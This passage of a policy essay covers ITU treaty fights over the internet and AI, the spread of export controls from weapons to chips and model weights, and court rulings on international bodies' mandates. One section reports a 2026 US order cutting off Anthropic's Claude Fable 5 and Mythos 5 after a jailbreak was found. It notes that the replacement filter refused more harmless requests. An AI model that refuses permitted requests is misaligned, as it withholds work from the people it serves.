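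The exclusion also limits only the treaty, so governments remain free to regulate speech at home. The United Arab Emirates wanted the minutes to record that the regulations would not affect states' own rules on content. A treaty that does not address content thus had some appeal for governments that censor, since it gives other countries no grounds to complain about censorship.

Resolution 3 quotes the Tunis text selectively. It refers to paragraph 35, on the sovereign right of states, and repeats the principle that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance. Egypt and Bulgaria asked for a reference to paragraph 55, which credits the existing arrangements and the private sector's leading role. The chair was willing to include both paragraphs, but Saudi Arabia refused.

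### Did the treaty open a door?

Those who thought the treaty barely touched the internet could point to its weak verbs and lack of enforcement. Its provisions on companies apply only to "authorized operating agencies", the firms that a government licenses or recognizes to run public international services. Some delegations had wanted the wider term "operating agencies", which could have reached companies that run private networks. The ITU's voluntary standards also remain voluntary under Article 1. The internet scholar Milton Mueller dismissed the alarm over Resolution 3, arguing that discussing the internet at the ITU harms nobody.

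The opposing argument was about what the treaty could lead to. Access Now's *Brief on Outcome of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013) acknowledged that the most threatening proposals had failed, but warned that some of the remaining provisions could lend legitimacy to more government authority. The activist Avri Doria thought "security", placed next to "robustness", must mean internet security. Another resolution suggested revising the treaty regularly, perhaps every eight years, so a cautious government could expect the next conference to start from the Dubai text. The chair had also shown he would settle a disputed point by asking what the majority wanted.

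The treaty's text supports the first view much more strongly. Governments that wanted to watch their citizens' messages were already doing so, and Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy and Technology considered the security article too vague even to recommend such monitoring. Kramer himself admitted a large gap between what was possible under the treaty and what was likely, according to Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT*. But the critics were right about the direction many members wanted to take, since Russia and its partners had put their aims in writing. The treaty was mild partly because the United States and its allies had fought hard over it.

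Some of the ITU's members tried to take over the internet and failed, but the organization itself did not try. Touré and his staff had an interest in a larger role, and he helped the majority by defending Resolution 3, but the ambitious proposals came from governments and telephone companies. These failed first because their sponsors wanted a treaty that the West would sign, and so kept weakening the text. When that did not work, the governments that objected could stay out of the treaty. The ITU also had no practical control over the internet, because ICANN kept the lists of names and addresses, the IETF wrote the rules, and private companies owned most of the cables. Governments would have less of this protection under an AI treaty that gave an international body direct control over something developers need, such as permission to train a model.

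### Two sets of rules and no agreement on a third

The Dubai treaty took effect on 1 January 2015, but the 1988 regulations still apply between two states unless both have accepted the new text. A telephone call from Lagos to Accra can fall under one set of rules and a call from Lagos to London under the other. This causes little trouble, because most operators rely on commercial contracts, which both versions allow.

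ITU members have not held another conference to revise the regulations. Expert groups reviewed them between 2017 and 2022 and remained divided over whether anyone still needed such a treaty.

The next dispute was about technical standards. In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei, together with Chinese state operators and the industry ministry, proposed that the ITU develop a "New IP" to replace the basic rules by which computers send each other data. Huawei argued that the existing rules could not guarantee the timing that remote surgery or holograms would need. Critics said that the IETF was already working on such problems and that the new design could make it easier for a government to identify users and cut them off. The IETF saw no need for the plan, and European and American officials opposed it. The ITU's study groups did not take it up, though parts of it reappeared later under other names.

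An ITU standard of this kind would have been voluntary, but it could still have spread without any government having to sign anything. Many developing countries base their technical rules and purchases on ITU standards, and Chinese suppliers would have been ready to sell them the equipment.

The September 2022 election for secretary-general became a contest over the same question. Russia nominated Rashid Ismailov, a former deputy minister who had also worked for Huawei, and the United States nominated Doreen Bogdan-Martin, a long-serving ITU official. A year earlier, Russia and China had jointly called for a larger ITU role in internet governance. Bogdan-Martin won by 139 votes to 25. The vote came seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine and was partly a judgment on the war, but it also showed that the majority in Dubai was not a permanent bloc.

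### From telephones to AI

The conference that elected Bogdan-Martin also adopted the ITU's first general resolution on AI, which Western governments had asked for. Canada and the United States submitted one draft, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), and European states submitted another.

The final version, ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), asks the organization to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" and to stay "within its mandate and core competencies". The staff are to help networks support AI and to use AI to make networks more efficient. Although the limit to ICTs looks narrow, it may exclude very little, like the IMF's test of what is "macro-critical", because ICT stands for information and communication technology and an AI model is an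 information technology.

Three years later, ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) described to the organization's council the "rapid growth" of its AI activities and increasing demands from members. That March, the ITU had adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models behind most AI products. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that a state-backed Chinese academy leads the effort to turn the standard into a testing system. At its AI summit in July 2026, the ITU also announced groups on AI in robots and on verifying the identity of AI agents. Testing a model's abilities is only loosely connected to running a telephone network, so this looks like an informal widening of the ITU's mandate, though companies and some governments joined willingly.

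The ITU has not claimed a power to regulate AI. At the same summit, it launched the AI for Good Global Commission with heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The commission deals with access, trust and digital divides, and can't make rules. Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy secretary-general, said binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach for now. His colleague Bilel Jamoussi called international standards the most practical starting point for cooperation. Standards can have force because a company that ignores them may find it harder to sell abroad, and whoever writes a benchmark helps decide what counts as a safe model.

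The United States had helped to start this work, but the Trump administration now wanted to restrict it. For the ITU's plenipotentiary conference, which sets the ITU's policies every four years, the administration proposed to bar the ITU from work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. The proposal would also have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the ITU's AI resolution, an odd change because the resolution was about ordinary uses such as running networks more efficiently. Anthony Rutkowski, a telecommunications consultant who wanted to keep the resolution's 2022 text, described the plan in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*. Five other proposals on the resolution, from Africa, Europe, Australia, the Arab states and a group of China, India and Vietnam, were modest.

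The ITU's AI work only partly fits Liu's theory of mission creep. The staff expanded their work on a subject the United States had favoured in 2022, but did not scale it back when a new administration took the opposite view. By then other members and many companies wanted the work, and each state has one vote.

In its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), the United States asked for no change to the ITU's constitution and convention. It argued that members could steer the organization better through resolutions, which are quicker to revise. This approach avoids a negotiation in which others might widen the basic treaties, but it is risky for a government worried about mission creep because it leaves the scope of the ITU's work to a majority vote at a conference held every four years.

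### The 2026 conference in Doha

The conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Members re-elected Bogdan-Martin with 164 of 173 votes. She ran unopposed as the American-sponsored candidate, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. The United States was therefore supporting the head of the organization while trying to shut down part of its work.

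Governments agreed to prioritize AI standards for security and interoperability, along with cheaper internet access and better protection for submarine cables, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. They also adopted the ITU's first resolution on lunar exploration, as Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reported. Lunar exploration is closer to the ITU's existing work than it sounds, because missions to the Moon need radio frequencies that do not interfere with one another.

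The argument over the internet also returned. Some governments wanted to renegotiate the 1988 and 2012 regulations, while others wanted to end the reviews. African states submitted an amendment on the review process two days before the opening, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other proposals would have given the ITU a larger role in internet addresses, domain name system security and the economics of connecting networks. The Internet Society, a non-profit group that supports the IETF, opposed new treaty talks, citing the split in Dubai.

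The closing announcement did not explain how governments had settled these proposals. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November, but only authorized users could open them, so the public could not yet check what had happened to the proposals or to the American wording on AI. Of the 179 member states that attended, 158 (88 percent) signed, compared with 59 percent in Dubai.

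## How did export controls spread from weapons to chips and AI models?

Export controls can spread without any international organization. A government can require companies by law to get an export licence before sending certain goods abroad. The licence usually names the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and officials can attach conditions, such as a ban on resale.

A control list gives technical descriptions of the goods that need an export licence. Many goods on modern lists are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A freeze dryer, for example, can preserve vaccines, but it can also turn a culture of anthrax into a stable powder. Many governments therefore control freeze dryers that have built-in sterilization and fall within a certain size range. A manufacturer that wants to sell one to a vaccine plant in Vietnam has to apply for a licence, and officials check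 whether the plant is genuine. Under what lawyers call a catch-all rule, a smaller machine needs a licence only if the seller knows, or the government warns it, that the buyer works on weapons.

### Suppliers' clubs without a treaty

Refusing a licence achieves little if a competitor in another country fills the order, so supplier countries try to keep similar control lists. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM. Working from Paris without a treaty, they kept arms, nuclear goods and many industrial products from the Soviet bloc and China. The industrial list included machine tools and later computers, so COCOM was a form of economic pressure from the start. A member needed the consent of all the others to make an exception. The members closed COCOM in March 1994.

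Four regimes coordinate controls today:

| Regime | Began | What prompted it | First subject | Later additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | India's nuclear test of 1974 | Nuclear material and equipment | Dual-use goods, 1992 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Iraq's use of chemical weapons | Ingredients of chemical weapons | Germs, toxins and laboratory equipment, early 1990s |
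| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | The spread of ballistic missiles | Missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead | Missiles for chemical and biological weapons, 1993 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | The end of COCOM | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Surveillance and intrusion tools, 2013 |

None of the four regimes has a founding treaty. Each has between 35 and 48 member governments, which agree on control lists by consensus. Each government then writes the list into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. China belongs to only one of them, the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

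The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has a small secretariat in Vienna, does not let members veto each other's exports, as COCOM did. Its founding document, the *Initial Elements*, leaves each government to decide on its own sales. It also states that the arrangement will not target any state and "will not impede bona fide civil transactions" (genuine civilian trade). This commitment resembles a scope clause, a treaty provision on what a body may deal with, but no court or inspector can hold a member to it.

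### How the common lists widened

The missile regime's 1987 guidelines covered only the delivery of nuclear weapons. Their main threshold was a missile able to carry 500 kilograms, a figure that reflected the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for 300 kilometres. Germs and nerve agents can weigh far less. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found chemical warheads for Iraq's Scud missiles. From January 1993 the guidelines covered delivery systems for all weapons of mass destruction, and members added missiles with a 300-kilometre range regardless of payload. This was the kind of spillover Haas described, and few governments would call it an abuse.

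A member can also loosen the rules on its own. In 2020 the United States failed to win consensus for treating large, slow drones more leniently, so it announced that it would interpret the guidelines that way anyway.

During the Arab uprisings, reporters and activists found that European companies were selling surveillance equipment to governments that used it against dissidents. France and Britain proposed controls, and in December 2013 the Wassenaar members expanded their control list to include systems that monitor internet traffic on a large scale and tools that create or operate "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. The list now covered goods that help a government watch its own citizens as well as goods that help an army fight.

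The wording on intrusion was too broad. Security researchers break into systems to find flaws before criminals do, and they share code that exploits those flaws with one another. Under a literal reading, a researcher in Texas might need a licence to report a flaw to a software company in Germany. In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the change and received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. That year HP withdrew support for a hacking contest in Tokyo because of legal uncertainty.

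The United States put its draft aside and went back to the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted the exchange of information needed to disclose flaws and respond to attacks. This change took four years because it also needed consensus, though the United States avoided much of the damage in the meantime by not applying the original text. The American rule, with further exceptions, took effect only in March 2022.

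The European Union extended the human-rights purpose in Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021. Member states could already control unlisted goods on human-rights grounds under their own laws. The new regulation added a common catch-all for surveillance technology. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted surveillance product if the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The EU's governments and parliament adopted this expansion formally and openly.

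### From common lists to American rules

Wassenaar makes decisions by consensus, which has worked badly since Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. Western governments have instead added items such as quantum computers to their national control lists and coordinated informally. The United States was already preparing a larger step in September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the country could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies. He said it had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

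On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the American licensing system, released controls restricting sales to China of chips above set performance levels and of the machines needed to make advanced chips. The controls also covered supercomputers. American law applies to many chips made abroad with American software or equipment, so a factory in Taiwan has to comply too. Under American pressure, Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023.

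*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim of US controls since 2022 as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get to build frontier models for "military and civilian purposes". Although that aim is hard to reconcile with Wassenaar's promise about civilian trade, the promise covers only what members do through the arrangement, and the United States was acting outside it.

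The Biden administration extended the controls to AI models in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) restricted the export of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone with enough computers can use to run a copy. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the bottom of the range that Stauffacher later proposed for a binding treaty, and exempted models whose developers publish the weights. The rule also created a worldwide licensing system for chips and capped how many most countries could buy, including American allies such as Poland.

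Most of these duties were to begin on 15 May 2025, four months after the rule was issued. Two days before they began, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Companies and allied governments had protested against the plan to ration chips to most of the world, and the new administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation.

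### Chips for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, from shipping its H20 chip to China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within the earlier limits. The administration relented after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to hand over 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. The Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi objected, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips" (quoted in Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

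A second deal covered the more powerful H200. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, told lawmakers in December 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50 percent of the proceeds. Huang suggested 15, and Trump settled on 25. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export-control law forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia's chips for China therefore went through the United States, where the government could collect its share as a tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

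The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions for the second deal. Until then, officials had presumed that they would refuse a licence to sell such chips to China. They would now judge each application on its merits if the chip's memory was slow enough and its "total processing performance" was below 21,000. This measure multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers used. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800 (990 × 16). Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so the presumption of refusal still applies to it.

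Some conditions concern security, such as requirements that the Chinese buyer screen its remote users and that an independent American laboratory test samples of the chips. Others protect American customers. The seller must show that the exports will not delay any US order or use up factory capacity that American buyers need, and shipments to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. BIS justified these terms as protecting a national lead in AI. They are also industrial policy, since the licensing office, which originally checked whether buyers made weapons, now has to forecast the American chip supply.

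The deals had sent very few H200s to China by July 2026, a Commerce official told Congress that month (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By November, documents released by a House committee showed approvals for nearly 580,000. Nvidia had announced two days earlier that it would stop selling the H200 in China.

### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organizations could use it, to defend computer systems. The American and British governments had tested Fable's safeguards before the release.

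Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed their findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The government acted within about 24 hours, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, in any country. That included foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality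 in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the administration had first tried to get the company to pause the release. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. After further tests, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. These are the company's own results, but the government published no evidence for its more alarming account.

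Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Earlier letters had never covered all foreigners worldwide. The government also had not restricted comparable models from other companies. Because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, some observers suspected retaliation.

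Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether the capability was unique to these models. They also asked who in the administration would decide when access could return, and by what criteria.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5's users regained access the next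 day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for the tests. These commitments were voluntary and built on earlier cooperation, but Anthropic made them while Lutnick controlled its access to foreign customers. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show new models to the government before release, but after the letter companies had good reason to doubt how voluntary the scheme was.

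### Is using a hosted model an export?

Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The Commerce Department therefore had to show that Anthropic was releasing controlled technology to its users, but not that anything had crossed a border.

When someone uses a hosted model, they receive its answers but the weights stay on the company's servers, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. BIS concluded in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and all three were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let BIS regulate remote access,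 which suggests that most members thought BIS lacked that power.

Commerce could reply that access to a model can be nearly as good as possession. A rival can train a copy on the model's answers to a huge number of questions, a practice known as distillation. But the Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner as a deemed export.

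A better argument is that a model's answers may be controlled. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. In an example from Just Security, code that a model writes for a missile's guidance system may be controlled technology even though the model is not. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought this reasoning might cover answers that help with cyberattacks, and considered the government's authority plausible overall. He wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which named the models but did not identify any dangerous kind of answer.

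The letter also relied on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of listed countries, including China and Russia. That rule might justify cutting off users in those countries, but it is a weak basis for cutting off a Canadian law office. Lutnick probably exceeded his powers by covering all access by all foreigners. A control on exporting the weights would have been much safer legally, though it would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive them.

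No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), and asked the court to cancel the order. Lutnick withdrew the order without conceding that he lacked the authority to issue it, and Legion dropped the case after access returned. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the case had been about whether an agency could "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning".

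### The rules at the end of 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been renting them from data centres in other countries. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres already serving such customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence.

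This deals with remote access more conventionally than the June letter did, because BIS regulates the export of a chip and asks how the buyer will use it. It does not have to argue that renting computer time is itself an export. But the effect on other countries is considerable. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur could need the US government's permission to serve a Chinese customer, even if Malaysian law allows it.

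The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that Lutnick had judged buyers there unusually likely to divert chips elsewhere. None of the five countries is under an arms embargo. BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, which the 2018 law allows, and will accept them until 19 January 2027.

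In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text. The administration now calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", which explains the odd substitution it proposed at the ITU.

The new rule removed most of the January 2025 framework, including its entry for model weights. BIS ended the year with no published control on the weights of advanced models, six months after Lutnick had claimed the power to control even access to them by letter. In November 2025, it had also suspended a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. A control that Washington can suspend in exchange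 for better trade terms has become partly an economic instrument.

### Would a treaty body have gone this far?

American officials have used export controls to stop companies from selling their products, which the IAEA, the WHO and the ITU cannot do. They have also used the controls to take a share of sales revenue, reserve factory capacity for domestic customers and decide who may use a commercial AI model. The regimes with no treaty body may therefore have moved furthest into economic regulation. If so, governments that reject an international AI body to protect their economies may have more to fear from export controls.

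One plausible reason for the difference is that an inspectorate or a health agency needs many members to agree before it gains a new power, and the states subject to that power are usually among them. Malaysia, by contrast, had no vote on the November rule. Anthropic's foreign customers had even less say, because the order came in a private letter on a Friday evening.

But the comparison with nuclear inspection is somewhat unfair, because export controls affected ordinary trade much more from the start. Every export control restricts trade from its first day, and COCOM's lists already covered industrial goods in 1949. Members of the multilateral regimes have also been fairly restrained. They widened the lists slowly and corrected their worst mistake, while the United States took the largest steps outside the regimes. The controls may have spread more because the United States controls the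 supply of chips and models than because the regimes lack an organization. Without that control, the regimes' informality would matter much less.

National controls can also be quicker to reverse. The worldwide chip caps lasted four months and the June order 18 days, whereas Wassenaar took four years to fix a definition. The pressure to reverse the national controls came largely from American companies and members of Congress, though allied governments also protested against the caps. A foreign company without such support could wait much longer for a reversal.

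An AI treaty might not replace these controls. Nuclear inspections and export controls have coexisted for half a century, and suppliers use the controls to press buyers into accepting more inspection. A country that let an AI body inspect its data centres might still need an American licence for the chips inside them, unless the treaty promised access to chips in return.

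## Does international law stop a body from exceeding its mandate?

A government may do anything that its own law and its treaties do not forbid, but an international organization has only the powers that its member states gave it for its purposes. Lawyers call this limit the principle of speciality, and they call an act outside those powers ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers". A government that thought an AI body was exceeding its mandate could therefore object on legal as well as political grounds, but it would need a court willing to hear the legal objection and a mandate clear enough to judge the body's actions by.

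### Farm workers, bakers and river captains

The early cases concerned the International Labour Organization (ILO), which the Treaty of Versailles created in 1919 to improve working conditions. By 1921 the ILO was planning rules for farm workers, and France objected that the treaty did not mention them. The ILO's conference voted 74 to 20 that it had the authority. France then went to the Council of the League of Nations, which asked the world court of the time for a non-binding advisory opinion.

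Opponents of the ILO's farm work argued that states had given up some of their sovereignty by creating the organization, so nobody should extend its powers by interpretation. The Permanent Court of International Justice saw "some force" in this in *Advisory Opinion No. 2* (1922), but said the answer always depended on what the treaty's terms meant. It found that the ILO could deal with farm labour because the treaty covered "conditions of labour" in general and farming employed more than half of the world's wage-earners. The Court added that governments had let the ILO discuss farming for two years without challenging its authority, which could have decided the question if the text had been ambiguous.

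On the same day, the judges answered a further French question, whether the ILO could also promote better methods of farm production. The ILO itself said it could not, and the Permanent Court of International Justice agreed in *Advisory Opinion No. 3* (1922). The court gave the example of a cloth factory, where the ILO could seek to protect the workers but could not try to improve the cloth. The ILO could still consider production methods when its proper work required this. For example, governments had already regulated white phosphorus and white lead internationally because these substances poisoned workers.

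A dispute over bakeries then tested how far such incidental regulation could go. In 1925 the ILO's conference adopted a draft convention to ban night baking by owners as well as employees. If owners had been exempt, they could have baked all night and undercut rivals who relied on staff. The employers' delegates doubted that a body created to protect workers could regulate an employer's own labour. The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Competence of the International Labour Organization to Regulate, Incidentally, the Personal Work* (1926) describes the dispute. The Court answered that the ILO could propose a law to protect workers that "also regulates incidentally the same work when performed by the employer himself", as quoted in Hansard (1926), the record of the British Parliament.

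These rulings were easier for governments to accept because the ILO could only propose conventions, which each government could decline to ratify. The European Commission of the Danube, which states set up in 1856 to keep the lower river open to shipping, had more power. It made navigation rules and fined captains who broke them. Romania accepted these powers as far upstream as the port of Galatz, but said that between Galatz and the next port, Braila, the commission could only maintain the channel and supply pilots.

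The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927) gave the classic statement of the principle of speciality in its opinion on the European Commission of the Danube. As "an international institution with a special purpose", the commission had only the functions its treaty gave it, but it could exercise them "to their full extent" unless the treaty imposed restrictions. Both governments that want to restrain an organization and the organization's own lawyers can therefore cite the opinion.

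Romania lost by nine votes to one. The commission had been punishing captains on the disputed stretch since at least the 1880s, and Romania said it had merely tolerated this. The judges replied that Romania had since ratified a 1921 treaty preserving the river's pre-war conditions, which turned any toleration into a legal right. An AI treaty could likewise turn tolerated practices into legal rights if its drafters wrote that inspections should continue "as before" without listing what inspectors had been doing. The quarrel over the Danube continued after the ruling, and LONSEA's *European Commission of the Danube*, an entry in a database of League-era organizations, records a separate arrangement for the disputed stretch in 1933.

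### The WHO's question about nuclear weapons

In May 1993 the World Health Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether, "in view of the health and environmental effects", a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law. The WHO's legal counsel had repeatedly warned that the organization was not competent to ask, according to Judge Shigeru Oda's separate opinion, as described in the Court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*.

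In the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges agreed with the counsel and declined, by 11 votes to 3, to answer the WHO's question. The UN Charter lets specialized agencies such as the WHO ask only legal questions "arising within the scope of their activities". The judges accepted that the question was a legal one, whatever the politics behind it, so the case depended on whether it fell within the scope of the WHO's work.

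The judges began with the 22 functions listed in the WHO's constitution. These allowed the WHO to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and to prepare to protect people if someone used them. But none of the functions depended on whether the cause of an injury was lawful. A hospital would treat burns and radiation sickness the same way whether or not the attack was legal, and the WHO would draw up the same plans. The judges therefore found no "sufficient connection" between the WHO's work and the legality of the weapons.

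The assembly had already argued that, since no health service could cope with a nuclear attack, the only remedy was "primary prevention", which required clarity about the law. The judges replied that the WHO could take only those preventive steps that fell within its listed functions. They also quoted a WHO expert group, which had said in 1987 that it was not the group's place to outline the political steps for removing the threat.

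Next, the judges considered whether the WHO had an unwritten power to raise the question, and found that its purposes did not make such a power necessary. They then looked at the wider UN system, in which the UN has general powers and each agency has its own sector. The WHO's sector is public health, and it may not "encroach on the responsibilities of other parts" of the system. Disarmament and the use of force are the UN's own responsibility. The judges reasoned that calling an agency "specialized" would mean very little if it could rule on the legality of any weapon that affected its goals.

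Supporters of the request also pointed out that the assembly had passed it by the required majority. The judges answered that a resolution can be properly passed and still exceed the organization's powers. This is the most useful part of the opinion for an outvoted government.

Three judges dissented. Mohamed Shahabuddeen thought the majority had misread the question. In his view, it was whether a member that used nuclear weapons would break its obligations under the WHO's constitution. Christopher Weeramantry argued that the WHO had good reason to ask about the greatest man-made threat to health, especially since the world would turn to the organization for help after an attack. Abdul Koroma stressed that the WHO deals primarily with preventive medicine.

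Shahabuddeen's objection is the hardest to answer. The majority said only that the WHO may not ask about its constitution in relation to matters outside its functions, which assumes that this matter was outside them. Weeramantry's argument would allow too much, because poverty, traffic and ordinary war also damage health on a huge scale. The majority's point about the UN system deals with that problem well, but only where another body is clearly responsible for the subject.

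The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the threat or use of nuclear weapons* (1996) records that the judges accepted a similar request from the UN General Assembly on the same day. The principle of speciality had therefore limited who could ask about nuclear weapons, but the court could still consider the subject. An AI body outside the UN system would lack the agreements between agencies that helped the judges determine the limits of the WHO's mandate.

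### How lawyers loosen the limit

No treaty can list every power an organization will need, so international law also recognizes implied powers. The International Court of Justice applied this principle in *Reparation for Injuries* (1949), after gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in September 1948. The UN Charter did not expressly allow the UN to claim compensation from a government, but the court held that it could, because an organization has the unwritten powers that are "essential to the performance of its duties". The court cited as precedent the 1926 bakery case, which concerned the powers of the International Labour Organization.

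The American judge, Green Hackworth, dissented in part. He would have implied a power only where the UN needed it to exercise one that the Charter expressly granted, whereas the majority reasoned more broadly from the organization's duties and purposes. The difference would matter a great deal for an AI body. If its treaty gave it the power to test models, Hackworth's approach might add a right to demand the computer access needed for the tests. The majority's approach could justify far more, because it would reason from the goal of preventing catastrophes.

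The International Court of Justice went further in 1962, when it ruled in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, by nine votes to five, that the costs of UN forces in the Middle East and the Congo were expenses of the organization. The Charter does not mention peacekeeping. The Soviet Union had refused to pay for either force, and France had refused to pay for the one in the Congo. The judges presumed that an act was within the UN's powers if it was "appropriate" for one of the UN's stated purposes, which is a much easier test to meet than "essential".

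The presumption helped the UN so much partly because the UN's purposes are broad, including world peace and cooperation on economic and social problems. It would do less for an AI body with one narrow purpose. States can also overcome the presumption. Supporters of the WHO's request relied on a later version of it and lost.

Later practice can also change what a treaty means. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must consider practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". For example, the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members for important Security Council decisions. The Council came to adopt such decisions even when a permanent member abstained, although no Charter amendment allowed this. In 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted the practice because UN members had generally accepted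 it.

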